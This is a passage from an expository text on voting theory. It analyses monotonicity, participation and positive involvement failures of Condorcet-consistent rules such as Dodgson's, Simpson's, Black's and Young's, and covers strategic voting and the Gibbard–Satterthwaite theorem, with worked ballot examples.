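| 9 | BDCA | BDCA |
| 9 | ABDC | ABDC |
| 5 | ACBD | ACBD |
| 5 | BACD | ABCD |

The majorities again form a cycle: A beats B by 29 to 14, B beats C by 23 to 20, and C beats A by 24 to 19. A needs three more votes to beat C, and each takes one swap. C needs only two more votes to beat B, but it is two places below B wherever it ranks below B, so it needs four swaps. A therefore wins with three swaps to C's four. When the last five voters move A to the top, C comes directly below B on their ballots, needs only two swaps, and wins. The same happens if only two of the five voters move A.

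### Counting missing votes instead

One repair is to ignore the distances and elect the candidate with the fewest missing votes in total. Durand describes this total as the fewest individual comparisons that voters would have to change if their ballots did not have to remain consistent rankings.

*Electing the candidate with the fewest missing votes is monotone and has the no-new-winners property.* Suppose that x passes y on one ballot.

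1. C(x,y) rises by one and x's other counts stay the same, so x's total of missing votes falls by one or stays the same.
2. C(y,x) falls by one and y's other counts stay the same, so y's total rises by one or stays the same.
3. No contest of a third candidate changes, and neither does its total.

The winner's total cannot rise and no rival's total can fall, so the score argument from the first section applies, except that the lowest score now wins. Any fixed order can then break ties. On the 19 ballots, D wins both times, with 2 missing votes to A's 3.

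Nicolaus Tideman proposed a similar rule, the *simplified Dodgson rule*. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whose margins of defeat have the smallest sum. This appears to be the version LeGrand prefers in his message about the 19 ballots, where D loses by 3 votes, A by 5 and B by 7. Steps 1 to 3 work the same way for margins. The separate check for a Condorcet winner matters only when contests tie, because a candidate with ties but no defeats also has a sum of 0. By the lemma from the section on Black's rule, this check does not break monotonicity.

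The two repairs can give different results even when the number of voters is odd, although Durand states that they coincide in that case. One defeat by three votes adds 3 to the margins and 2 to the missing votes, whereas two defeats by one vote add 2 to both. A candidate with the single larger defeat can therefore tie on missing votes with a candidate that has the two narrow defeats, but lose to it on margins.

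Tideman's version also has the advantage of being *homogeneous*, which means that copying every ballot the same number of times never changes the winner. Dodgson's rule is not homogeneous. In a 12-voter example in Brandt, candidate A wins with three swaps against four for D, but if every voter is tripled, D wins with six swaps against seven for A. The winner changes because D has two ties, and breaking a tie takes one vote however large the electorate is, while the number of votes needed to reverse a defeat grows with every copy.

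### Why three candidates are safe

Brandt reports that Fishburn proved in 1982 that Dodgson's rule is monotone with three candidates but not with more. This is because, with three candidates, the number of swaps needed never exceeds the number of missing votes.

*With three candidates x, a and b, the Dodgson score of x equals x's total of missing votes.*

1. The score cannot be lower than this total, because a swap supplies at most one missing vote.
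2. Suppose that x is still missing votes against a. If a stands directly above x on some ballot, one swap there supplies a missing vote.
3. If a stands directly above x on no ballot, then every ballot that ranks a above x reads abx. These ballots make up at least half of the total, since x does not beat a. All of them also rank b above x, so x does not beat b either, and one swap of b and x supplies a missing vote.
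4. So as long as x is missing votes against anyone, some single swap supplies one, and the total number of swaps equals the total number of missing votes.

So with three candidates, Dodgson's rule elects the candidate with the fewest missing votes, and it is monotone and has the no-new-winners property. The same argument works for the tie-or-beat version if "more than half" replaces "at least half".

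With three candidates, an odd number n of voters and no Condorcet winner, each candidate loses exactly one contest. The number of votes it needs to gain to win that contest is (n+1)/2 minus its Simpson score, so Dodgson's and Simpson's rules elect the same candidates, as *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* states. With an even number of voters, the two rules can elect different candidates. On the ballots abc and cab, a and c tie under Simpson's rule, but Dodgson's rule elects a alone because a has one tie to break and c has two.

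Step 3 fails with a fourth candidate. Some of the ballots that rank a above x can now have b between a and x, and others c, so that neither b nor c is above x on half of all ballots. In the original 19-ballot example, C, A and E each come between B and D on different ballots. D already beats all three, so moving up past them does not help D.

### Monotone rules that stay close to Dodgson's

Caragiannis and colleagues ask how far one must depart from the Dodgson score to get a monotone rule. They consider scores that are at least the Dodgson score and at most ρ times it, and elect the candidate with the lowest score. Any such score is 0 for a Condorcet winner and positive for every other candidate, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent.

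Multiplying the number of missing votes by m, the number of candidates, gives a score of this kind with ρ = m. The Dodgson score is at least the number of missing votes and at most m times that number, because lifting x to the top of one ballot for each missing vote takes at most m − 1 swaps per ballot.

Their most accurate rule, M, has ρ = 2. It elects every Dodgson winner, plus any candidate who must also win to preserve monotonicity. These are the candidates who would be Dodgson winners on a different set of ballots that turns into the present one when voters raise them. By the halving result above, such a candidate never needs more than twice as many swaps as the current Dodgson winner, which gives the factor of 2.

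No monotone approximation of Dodgson's rule can guarantee a factor below 2. The proof uses five candidates and 18k voters, for any whole number k. Candidates a, b and c form a cycle and each need 2(k+1) swaps to become the Condorcet winner, while d and e need many more. Whichever of a, b and c the rule elects, lifting that candidate by one place on a certain 2k ballots reduces the number of swaps a rival needs to k+1. By monotonicity, the lifted candidate must still win, although it needs 2(k+1) swaps. The approximate score must therefore give the rival at least twice the number of swaps it needs.

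| Score | ρ | Time needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | exponential in general |
| Q, a version of M based on linear programming | 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m−1)), which grows like log m | polynomial |
| m times the missing votes | m | polynomial |
| Tideman's simplified score, rescaled | of order m log m | polynomial |

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can have a factor that grows more slowly than log m. The rescaled version of Tideman's score has the largest factor in the table, but it is homogeneous. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no homogeneous rule can have a factor that grows more slowly than m log m.

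M has been taken to show that Dodgson's rule is "not fundamentally far from being monotonic". That is right for winning sets, but M does not work when only one candidate can win. On the original 19 ballots M elects only A. After the two voters lift A, M elects both D, the Dodgson winner, and A, whom monotonicity requires it to keep. M therefore lacks the no-new-winners property and, like Fishburn's rule, fails under some tie-breaking orders, here any that puts D ahead of A. Counting missing votes avoids this but gives a larger factor.

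*Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010) objects that the homogeneous rule of Caragiannis and colleagues is complicated and arguably not very natural, and turns to Simpson's rule instead. The objection applies more to the rescaled score than to the rule itself, which only adds up margins of defeat. Simpson's score still gives bounds on Dodgson's. If x is missing t votes against its worst opponent, it needs at least t swaps and at most (m−1)²t, because it is missing at most t votes against each of its m−1 rivals and gaining each vote takes at most m−1 swaps.

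### How serious the failure is

Fishburn called Dodgson's rule the least attractive of the rules he compared in 1977, because it can be very hard to compute, is not monotone, and can elect a candidate from outside the top tier. He considered violations of monotonicity "rather serious", since more support should not hurt a candidate. Brandt adds that Dodgson's rule, like Simpson's and Young's, can elect a candidate who loses to every rival, and that adding a near-copy of a losing candidate can change Dodgson's winner. He notes that other Condorcet-consistent rules, such as ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, avoid all these defects and are easy to compute.

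The hardness of computing the score is the easier objection to answer. *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners* studies a fast method that usually finds the winner, although the worst cases remain hard. McCabe-Dansted (2010), in *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity*, argues that Fishburn's limit version expresses Dodgson's principle better than the usual rule does. Its winner can be found in polynomial time, and for a given number of candidates its scores differ from the Dodgson scores by at most a fixed amount. But the limit version still fails on the 19 ballots, so it solves only the computational problem.

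The best argument for Dodgson's rule on monotonicity is that a ballot is a ranking, so changing one comparison can force a change in another. If a voter with the ranking ABCDE comes to prefer D to B but still ranks B above C, they must also rank D above C. Counting swaps includes this extra change, while counting missing votes leaves it out.

The extra change has no bearing on whether D is the Condorcet winner, because D was already beating C. Whether that change is needed depends on where voters place candidates who pose no threat to D. In the 19-ballot example, D was two votes short of beating everyone and A was three votes short, both before and after the change. On that measure, the surprising result is A's original victory, which depended on the two BADEC voters ranking A between B and D. When they moved A above B, D was left directly below B and no longer had to pass A first.

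It is less clear how often such failures occur. Brandt and Caragiannis et al. prove that they exist and bound their size, but do not measure their frequency. A failure requires at least four candidates and no Condorcet winner before or after the lift, which excludes most real elections. The published examples also require a cycle or a tie near the top, a rival who is close to winning, and voters who rank the winner where it blocks that rival. A committee that uses the rule would therefore seldom meet a failure, and would have trouble recognising one, because the ballots of a single election do not show that the loser would have won with less support.

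## Adding voters instead of changing ballots: what Condorcet consistency costs

Monotonicity compares two elections with the same voters, and Condorcet consistency never forces a rule to violate it. But it can force a violation of the corresponding condition for adding a voter. Lifting a candidate by one place on a ballot changes one pairwise contest, while a new ballot changes all of them, including those between the winner's rivals. A voter who ranks x first and y second gives x one more vote against y, but also gives y one more vote against every candidate except x.

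### How a voter can lose by turning up

*Participation* requires that a voter never get a worse result by casting a sincere ballot than by staying away. *Positive involvement* requires only that adding a ballot that ranks a winner first never make that winner lose. For rules that always elect one candidate, participation implies positive involvement, because a voter whose ballot makes their favourite lose would have done better by staying away. Positive involvement and monotonicity are independent. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, note that instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places, satisfies positive involvement but not monotonicity.

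Eight ballots are enough to show that Black's rule violates participation. Suppose four voters cast bca and three cast cab. Candidate b beats both a and c by 4 to 3 and wins. An eighth voter then casts abc. Candidates a and b now tie at 4–4, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the Borda count decides, with 10 points for c, 9 for b and 5 for a. By voting, the eighth voter has changed the winner from b, their second choice, to c, their last.

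Fishburn and Brams introduced the term *no-show paradox* in 1983 for cases like this one, where a candidate wins because of a ballot that ranks that candidate last. Hervé Moulin later applied the term to every violation of participation, and this section uses it in that sense.

### Moulin's theorem

Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, no Condorcet-consistent rule that always elects a single candidate satisfies participation. An example of how this conflict arises under Simpson's rule starts with the six ballots abdc, bdca, bdca, cabd, cabd and dcab, and adds a seventh.

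| | Simpson score, six ballots | With abcd added | With dcba added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **b** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **c** | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **d** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Candidates b and c tie on the six ballots. If the tie-break favours b, adding a voter with the ranking abcd makes c win. If it favours c, adding a voter with the ranking dcba makes b win. In both cases the added voter would have got a better result by abstaining. This happens because b's worst opponent is a, while c's worst opponent is d. The ballot abcd ranks a above b and c above d, so it raises c's score but not b's.

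Moulin's proof needed 25 voters, and Keyvan Kardel later reduced this to 21. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) reduced it to 12 with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Their proof starts from ten ballots: 2 abdc, 3 bdca, 3 cabd and 2 dcab. Exchanging a with d and b with c produces the same ten ballots, so the proof only has to refute the case in which the rule elects a or b.

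If a voting rule satisfies participation, a winner still wins when voters who rank it first join or when voters who rank it last leave.

1. Two abcd voters join. The winner must still be a or b, or they would have done better by staying away.
2. Suppose it is a. Two bdca voters leave and one acdb voter joins, so a still wins. But c now beats each of the others by 6 to 5, so the rule must elect c.
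3. Suppose instead it is b. One dcab voter leaves, and b still wins. Then two cabd voters leave. Since they must not gain by leaving, the winner is b or d.
4. If it is b, two badc voters join and b still wins. But a now beats b and c by 6 to 5 and d by 7 to 4.
5. If it is d, one abcd voter leaves and three dcba voters join, so d still wins. But b now beats a and c by 6 to 5 and d by 7 to 4.

Every case ends in a contradiction, and no election in the proof has more than 12 voters. If there are more than four candidates, the extra ones go at the bottom of every ballot, where a rule with both properties never elects them.

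Twelve voters is the smallest possible bound, because for four candidates and up to 11 voters the solver found a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation. The rule is a look-up table with 1,204,215 entries, and it elects a Simpson winner in 99.8% of them. A committee of 11 could therefore avoid the paradox by using the table, but not by using Simpson's rule, which fails with seven voters.

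The conflict remains when ties are allowed, but it can take more voters to appear. It starts at 17 voters if voters judge a winning set by the member they like best, and at 14 if they judge it by the member they like least. If the rule must satisfy both versions of participation, the conflict starts at 12 again.

### Three candidates

With three candidates, Moulin showed that Simpson's rule satisfies participation for any number of voters if a fixed order breaks ties. Brandt, Dong and Peters prove, also for three candidates, that a homogeneous Condorcet-consistent rule must always choose from among Simpson's winners if it satisfies participation when voters judge a winning set by their favourite member.

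Simpson's rule, leximin and Nanson's rule all escape the paradox. Young's rule and the tie-or-beat version of Dodgson's rule also escape it, and they elect the same candidates as Simpson's rule when there are three candidates. Black's, Copeland's and Fishburn's rules do not escape it. For Copeland's and Fishburn's rules, suppose the ballots are abc, bca, bca, cab and cab, which form a cycle in which all three candidates win. If a sixth voter casts acb, b and c tie while c still beats a, so c wins alone under both rules, and a drops out of the winning set despite gaining a first place.

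Small differences in a rule's definition can determine whether a new voter hurts their favorite candidate. Some authors use a version of Nanson's rule that drops only candidates strictly below the average Borda total, instead of those at or below it. On the ballots 2 acb, 2 bac and 2 cba, all three candidates tie under either version. After one cab voter joins, the totals are c 8, a 7 and b 6, with an average of 7. Nanson's original rule drops a and b and elects c. The other version drops only b, and a then beats c by 4 to 3, so c is no longer among the winners.

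A related paradox affects every Condorcet-consistent rule, even with three candidates. *Reinforcement* requires that, when two separate groups of voters have winners in common, the two groups together elect exactly those candidates. Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies this requirement. Nine voters are enough to prove it. Suppose the first group casts 2 abc, 2 bca and 2 cab. By symmetry, we may assume that a is among the winners. Suppose the second group casts 2 acb and 1 cab, which makes a the Condorcet winner. Reinforcement then requires a to win alone in the combined electorate, but c beats both a and b there by 5 to 4, so Condorcet consistency requires c to win alone.

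Brandt, Dong and Peters show that the conflict already arises with eight voters, and that a refinement of Simpson's rule avoids it with seven. If the rule must also treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, the conflict arises with five voters.

### Simpson's rule and positive involvement

Moulin's theorem leaves open whether a Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy positive involvement, and Simpson's rule does.

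*Adding a ballot that ranks x first keeps x among Simpson's winners and adds no new winners.*

1. The ballot raises every one of x's head-to-head counts by one, so x's score rises by exactly one.
2. It raises each of a rival's counts by at most one, so no rival's score rises by more than one.
3. If x had the highest score, alone or tied, it still does. A rival level with x afterwards must have been level with x before.

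Because there are no new winners, x also remains the winner when a fixed order breaks ties. A voter who fears the no-show paradox under Simpson's rule can therefore rank first the candidate who would win without them, instead of staying home. In the seven-ballot example, the abcd voter could have kept b as the winner by voting bacd.

The other five rules violate positive involvement. Copeland's, Fishburn's, Black's and Dodgson's rules do so on the 19-ballot example, where A is among the winners under each. Suppose up to four new voters join, all casting ADBEC.

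| New voters | D against A | D against B | Copeland and Fishburn | Black | Dodgson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12–7 | 8–11 | A, B, D | A | A |
| 1 | 12–8 | 9–11 | A, B, D | A | A |
| 2 | 12–9 | 10–11 | A, B, D | A | A, D |
| 3 | 12–10 | 11–11 | D | A | A, D |
| 4 | 12–11 | 12–11 | D | D | D |

Each new voter ranks A first and D second, yet A loses under all four rules by the time the fourth has voted. The new ballots reduce D's lead over A, but they help D more by adding votes for it against B.

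This example follows a general pattern that Joaquín Pérez described in 1995, adapting an argument of Moulin's. In *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*, Holliday (2024) calls a candidate x *defensible* if, for every y who beats x, some candidate beats y by at least as large a margin.

*A Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies positive involvement elects only defensible candidates.* Suppose the rule elects x, y beats x by a margin of k, and no candidate beats y by k or more.

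1. Margins on the same set of complete ballots are either all odd or all even, so nobody beats y by more than k − 2.
2. Add k − 1 ballots that rank x first and y second. Then y still beats x by one vote and now beats everyone else by at least one, so y is the Condorcet winner.
3. Positive involvement requires x to win still, and Condorcet consistency requires y to win alone, which is a contradiction.

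On the 19 ballots, A loses to D by five votes, while D's only defeat is by three. B loses to A by seven votes, while A's only defeat is the one to D. Any Condorcet-consistent rule that does not elect D on these ballots therefore violates positive involvement.

### Young's rule and other cases in the literature

Young's rule elects D on the 19 ballots, and published accounts of the rule can be confusing. In *The Strong No Show Paradoxes are a common flaw in Condorcet voting*, Pérez (2001) considers two paradoxes: a ballot can make the voter's favourite lose, or make the voter's least-preferred candidate win. He finds that every Condorcet-consistent rule he knows of, except Simpson's and Young's, suffers from both. Brandt, Geist and Peters take this to mean that Young's rule satisfies positive involvement. But an earlier version, *A Strong No Show Paradox is a common flaw in Condorcet Voting*,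 covers only the first paradox and exempts only Simpson's rule.

Young's rule fails in an example with seven candidates and the ballots xpqryst, qrsytpx, rstypqx, stpyqrx and tpqyrsx. Candidates x, p, q, r, s and t tie for first with a Young score of 2. Candidate y scores 0, because every ballot ranks three of p, q, r, s and t above y, so at least one of the five beats y in any set of these ballots. Now a voter casts xypqrst. Candidate y ties with each of the five at 3–3 and beats x by 4 to 2, which makes y the only weak Condorcet winner. So y wins alone, and x loses because of a new ballot that ranks x first. A second identical ballot makes y the Condorcet winner, so the strict version of Young's rule fails too.

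Young's rule does avoid the second paradox. Adding a ballot that ranks x last cannot lower any candidate's score, and it raises x's score only if some group that works for x still works after the new voter joins. Before the new voter joined, x must have beaten every rival in that group, so the group could have added any other voter instead. The largest group that works for x can therefore grow only if it already contained every original voter, in which case x was the Condorcet winner.

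Positive involvement also depends on the new ballot ranking the winner alone in first place. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* shows that if ballots may contain ties and there are at least four candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule produces both paradoxes. The proof for Simpson's rule fails because a ballot that ranks x level with y adds nothing to x's count against y. For ballots without ties, *Condorcet Consistency and the strong no show paradoxes* (Kasper, Peters and Vermeulen, 2019) identifies the largest Condorcet-consistent rule that avoids both paradoxes, and every other such rule is a refinement of it.

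### What positive involvement costs in turn

Simpson's rule can elect a Condorcet loser, as in Darlington's village. Holliday's 2024 theorem shows that this is hard to repair. It lists four reasonable requirements:

- the rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one;
- it never elects a Condorcet loser;
- it satisfies positive involvement;
- it is *resolvable*, meaning that one extra voter can always break a tie.

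No rule meets all four if its result depends only on how the margins rank by size. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves this without that restriction, using elections with five candidates and a slightly stronger form of resolvability. This form requires that, for any tied candidate, one extra voter can make that candidate the sole winner. The result still holds if breaking a tie may take up to n extra voters, for any fixed n.

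Any three of the requirements are compatible. The Borda count meets all but the first, Simpson's rule all but the second, and ranked pairs all but the third. (If every ballot must be a complete ranking, Simpson's rule can leave ties that one voter cannot settle in favour of a chosen candidate, and leximin is the example instead.) Split Cycle, a rule that disregards a defeat if it is the narrowest, or tied for narrowest, in some cycle, meets all but the fourth. Of the 1,920 essentially different patterns of unequal margins that Holliday counted among four candidates, Split Cycle leaves a tie in 104 and Simpson's rule in none. A Condorcet-consistent rule that never elects a Condorcet loser and never violates positive involvement must therefore leave some ties that are not close calls.

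### Woodall's list

Woodall asked which of his nine kinds of monotonicity a Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy. For each kind, the table lists the change that should not harm a candidate x.

| Property | Change to the ballots | Compatible with the Condorcet principle? |
|---|---|---|
| mono-raise | x moves up and the others keep their order | yes |
| mono-append | voters who left x off add x at the end | yes |
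| mono-add-plump | new voters list only x | yes |
| mono-remove-bottom | voters who rank x last withdraw | yes |
| mono-add-top | new voters rank x first | yes, but see below for incomplete ballots |
| mono-raise-random | x moves up and the voter may rearrange everyone below x | no |
| mono-sub-top | voters replace their ballots with any that rank x first | no |
| mono-raise-delete | x moves up and the voter deletes everyone below x | no, if ballots may be incomplete |
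| mono-sub-plump | voters replace their ballots with ones that list only x | no, if ballots may be incomplete |

A single example rules out both mono-raise-random and mono-sub-top. It has 3 ballots each of abc, bca and cab, and 2 each of acb, bac and cba. Renaming the candidates in a cycle leaves these ballots unchanged, so we may assume that a wins. The two bac voters then move a to the top, one casting abc and the other acb. Candidate c now beats both a and b by 8 to 7, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must elect c. This is a weak objection to Condorcet consistency, because c beats b only because the voter who switched from bac to acb also moved c above b.

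When ballots can be incomplete, no Condorcet-consistent rule can satisfy both mono-add-top and a condition proposed by Woodall. His condition is that a candidate who appears on fewer ballots than another has first places should not be the likelier of the two to win. Suppose that 11 voters list a and then b, 7 list only b, and 12 list only c. Woodall's condition rules out a, who appears on 11 ballots while c has 12 first places. If b wins, adding two ballots that list b and then a makes a the Condorcet winner. If c wins, adding five ballots that list c and then b makes b the Condorcet winner. In both cases the original winner loses after gaining first places, which violates mono-add-top. Young's rule elects a here, as does Simpson's rule if it compares margins. If Simpson's rule compares counts instead, it elects c, but that version is not Condorcet-consistent when ballots are incomplete.

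Woodall concludes that the Condorcet principle is undesirable when voters may leave candidates off their ballots. He proposes a rule, *descending acquiescing coalitions*, which satisfies participation and most of the listed properties but sometimes fails to elect a Condorcet winner.

### How much the failures should count

Holliday and Pacuit describe two reactions to a rule that violates positive involvement or monotonicity. One is to treat the violation as serious only if it happens often enough. The other is to treat it as a sign that the rule chooses winners in a mistaken way, which casts doubt on its results even where no violation occurs.

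Felsenthal and Nurmi call monotonicity failures the most serious defect a voting procedure can have and suggest that they may be reason enough to reject a procedure outright. They include cases where adding ballots that rank a candidate first harms that candidate. Rejecting every procedure with such failures would leave only Simpson's rule among the six.

In *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, Felsenthal (2010) compared 17 procedures and found every Condorcet-consistent one open to the no-show paradox, but still recommended using one of them. He considered this paradox less serious than what he called cardinal sins, which include violating monotonicity when the electorate is fixed. He also argued that a paradox is easier to tolerate if it occurs only when majorities form a cycle. His final choice was between Copeland's rule and Kemeny's, which finds the ranking that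 agrees most with the voters and elects the candidate at its top. He rejected Simpson's and Young's rules because they can elect a Condorcet loser.

The argument from cycles needs a qualification. One ballot cannot replace one Condorcet winner with another, because the margin between them would have to shift by at least two votes and a single ballot shifts it by one. So whenever a single voter loses by turning up, there is no Condorcet winner in at least one of the two elections, with or without that ballot. The election with the ballot may still have one. Under Black's rule, suppose 4 voters cast bac, 3 cast acb and 1 casts cba. Candidate a beats c, loses to b and has 10 Borda points to b's 9, while b and c tie, so a wins. If a ninth voter casts abc, b beats both rivals by 5 to 4 and wins as the Condorcet winner, although the ninth voter prefers a and would have done better to stay away.

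How often violations occur supports the milder view when there are few candidates. Holliday and Pacuit cite simulations of six Condorcet-consistent rules. With four candidates, every rule except Copeland's violated participation in under 4% of elections, under every model of voters' preferences. The rate rises considerably with more candidates, and their own simulations show the same trend for positive involvement.

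They also argue that raw rates understate the problem. Most rules agree in most elections, so a choice between a rule that satisfies positive involvement and one that does not should rest on the elections where the two disagree. The rate of violations should also be compared with how often a single voter can make any candidate lose. After both corrections, much of a voter's influence works against the voter's own favourite under some of the rules that violate positive involvement.

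Participation is a less convincing requirement than positive involvement. Under participation, the ballot abcd counts as support for b over c, but the same ballot ranks a above b, and in a cycle a may threaten b but not c. Holliday and Pacuit reject participation as a general requirement for this reason. Positive involvement is harder to dismiss, because a ballot that ranks x first supports x against every other candidate.

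Even so, violations of positive involvement count against particular rules more than against the Condorcet principle. On the 19 ballots, D needed four new supporters to become the Condorcet winner and A needed six, yet A was among the winners under four rules and won alone under two of them. When the four ADBEC voters joined, D became the Condorcet winner, which showed that the case for A had been weak.

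Young proved in 1975 that, among rules that treat voters alike and candidates alike and do not let a tiny group overturn a huge one, only scoring rules satisfy reinforcement. A scoring rule gives points for each position on a ballot, as plurality and the Borda count do. These rules can fail to elect a Condorcet winner alone. Take the ballots abc, abc, bac, bca and cab. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, beating both b and c by 3 to 2. But a and b each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every scoring rule gives them the same total, and none can elect a alone.

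## What monotonicity does and does not prevent in strategic voting

A voter votes strategically by casting an insincere ballot to get a better winner. A monotone single-winner rule limits this in one way, because no voter or group can make a losing candidate win just by moving that candidate down, or make a winner lose just by moving that candidate up. These two conditions are equivalent, since if lowering x made x win, moving x back up would make x lose.

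A rule that violates monotonicity can therefore reward voters for ranking their favourite lower. If the two voters who change ballots in the 19-ballot example sincerely rank ABDEC, Dodgson's rule elects D, but they can elect their favourite, A, by casting BADEC. The examples for plurality run-off and for Fishburn's rule with fixed-order tie-breaking work the same way when their ballot changes are reversed.

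Monotone rules still allow two more familiar strategies. A voter *buries* a strong opponent of their favourite by ranking that opponent lower than they sincerely would. A voter *compromises* by ranking an acceptable candidate higher than they sincerely would, to keep out someone worse. Neither strategy violates monotonicity, because the buried candidate moves down and loses, and the compromise candidate moves up and wins.

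### Burying a rival under Black's rule

Black's rule elects A on the 19 ballots, because there is no Condorcet winner and A has 54 Borda points to D's 49. The eight DACEB voters prefer D. If they all cast DCAEB, A's total falls to 46 and D wins with 49. A still beats C, by 11 to 8 instead of 19 to 0, so every pairwise contest has the same winner and the Borda totals still decide the election. D would also win if only six of the eight voters switched, and five would produce a tie between A and D.

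Pushing A further down can backfire. If all eight voters cast DCEBA, B beats A by 14 to 5 and C, D and E by 11 to 8 each. B then wins as the Condorcet winner, although these voters sincerely rank B last. The result depends on how many of them cast that ballot.

| DACEB voters who cast DCEBA | A's Borda total | D's Borda total | B against A | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 49 | 6–13 | A |
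| 1 | 51 | 49 | 7–12 | A |
| 2 | 48 | 49 | 8–11 | D |
| 3 | 45 | 49 | 9–10 | D |
| 4 | 42 | 49 | 10–9 | B |
| 8 | 30 | 49 | 14–5 | B |

If two or three voters rank A last, their favourite wins, but if a fourth does the same, they get their worst result. The milder ballot DCAEB avoids this risk here because it keeps A above B.

### Every cycle gives some group an opening

Compromising works against every Condorcet-consistent rule when there is no Condorcet winner.

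*If the number of voters is odd and there is no Condorcet winner, some group of voters can get a winner they all prefer under any Condorcet-consistent single-winner rule.*

1. Let w be the winner. Since w is not the Condorcet winner and no contest ties, some candidate y beats w.
2. A majority of voters therefore prefer y to w. Suppose they all move y to the top.
3. Now y is first on more than half of the ballots, so y beats everyone and the rule must elect y.

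A smaller group is often enough. On the 19 ballots, it takes two to four voters, whichever of the three leading candidates the rule elects.

| Elected | Voters who can gain | Ballot they cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | two of the BEDAC voters | DBEAC | D beats B 10–9 and is the Condorcet winner |
| D | four of the ABCDE voters | BACDE | B beats A 10–9 and is the Condorcet winner |
| B | three of the DACEB voters | ADCEB | A beats D 10–9 and is the Condorcet winner |

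The same three DACEB voters could also defeat C or E, since they prefer A to both. So monotonicity does not affect whether a group can manipulate this election.

### The two impossibility theorems

A single-winner rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a winner they prefer by casting an insincere ballot, whatever the other ballots are. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that this is almost impossible.

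*Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: if a single-winner rule accepts every ranking and can elect any of three or more candidates, it is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, which always elects the first choice of one particular voter.*

With three or more voters, no Condorcet-consistent rule is a dictatorship, because the other voters can make someone else the Condorcet winner. Such a rule can also elect any candidate, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem none is strategy-proof when there are three or more candidates. The theorem concerns what a voter could achieve knowing all the other ballots, whereas regret-free truth-telling concerns a voter who sees only the winner.

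Muller and Satterthwaite found in 1977 that strategy-proofness is a form of monotonicity, now called Maskin monotonicity. A rule is Maskin monotone if the winner keeps winning after any ballot change in which no voter newly ranks another candidate above the winner. Ordinary monotonicity covers only changes that move the winner up and keep the other candidates in the same order. Maskin monotonicity also covers any rearrangement of the candidates below the winner or of those above.

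*Muller–Satterthwaite equivalence: a single-winner rule that accepts every ranking is strategy-proof exactly when it is Maskin monotone.*

1. Suppose the rule is not Maskin monotone. Then one voter can change a ballot, without newly ranking anyone above the winner x, and some y wins instead. (If several voters change, look at the first change that makes x lose.)
2. If the old ballot ranks y above x, a voter who sincerely holds that ranking gains by casting the new one. If it ranks x above y, so does the new one, and a voter who sincerely holds the new ranking gains by casting the old one. Either way, the rule is not strategy-proof.
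3. Conversely, suppose the rule is not strategy-proof. Then a voter whose sincere ballot elects s can elect a preferred candidate t by casting another ballot.
4. Consider a third ballot, with t first and s second. Compared with the insincere ballot, it ranks nobody newly above t, so Maskin monotonicity would require t to win. Compared with the sincere ballot, it ranks nobody newly above s, because t was already there, so s would have to win too. The rule therefore cannot be Maskin monotone.

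In the burying example, D is first on both DCAEB and DACEB. When the eight voters return to their sincere ballots, none of them moves another candidate above D, yet D loses to A.

For two voters and three candidates there are 3<sup>36</sup> possible single-winner rules, about 150 million billion. Munie, Tang and Shoham (2009), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Voting Rules*, report that only 17 are Maskin monotone. Three of these always elect the same candidate, two are dictatorships, and the other twelve choose between only two of the three candidates.

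### No Condorcet-consistent rule is Maskin monotone

For three voters, the cycle of abc, bca and cab ballots gives a direct proof.

1. The rule must elect one of the three candidates. Renaming the candidates in a cycle gives the same three ballots, so we may assume that a wins.
2. The abc voter now casts acb. Candidate a is still first on that ballot and the other ballots are the same, so Maskin monotonicity requires a to win.
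3. But c now beats a by 2 to 1 and b by 2 to 1, so Condorcet consistency requires c to win.

Arribillaga and colleagues use the same cycle, but in their printed proof the first voter changes to cba. Maskin monotonicity does not apply to that change in either direction, because it moves b and c above a, and undoing it moves a and b above c. Having the voter change to acb instead fixes the proof.

The conflict arises only when some of the ballots in question produce no Condorcet winner. If x is the Condorcet winner and nobody newly ranks another candidate above x, x's pairwise counts cannot fall, so x remains the Condorcet winner. A group also cannot gain by replacing one Condorcet winner, s, with another, t, because all its members would have to prefer t to s, and their sincere ballots already give t all their votes against s. To defeat a Condorcet winner, a group must therefore create a cycle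 or a tie, which it can do only by burying the winner below some third candidate.

This helps to explain a measurement by Munie and colleagues, who counted how often pairs of elections violate Maskin monotonicity. They checked every pair for three candidates and up to seven voters, and a million random pairs for larger electorates. Copeland's and Simpson's rules had fewer violations than plurality, the Borda count and plurality run-off for every number of voters, and Simpson's had slightly fewer than Copeland's. As the electorate grows, the share of violating pairs falls towards zero, but the share of elections that belong to at least one violating pair rises and includes nearly all large elections.

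### One-way monotonicity

All reasonable voting rules violate Maskin monotonicity, so it cannot distinguish between them, and ordinary monotonicity excludes only a few. Sanver and Zwicker propose a condition of intermediate strength, *one-way monotonicity*. Suppose that one voter changes the winner from s to t by changing ballots. One-way monotonicity requires that the voter ranked s above t on the first ballot or t above s on the second. It therefore prevents a voter from making s lose to t by raising s from below t to above t. Requiring both rankings, rather than at least one, makes the condition equivalent to strategy-proofness.

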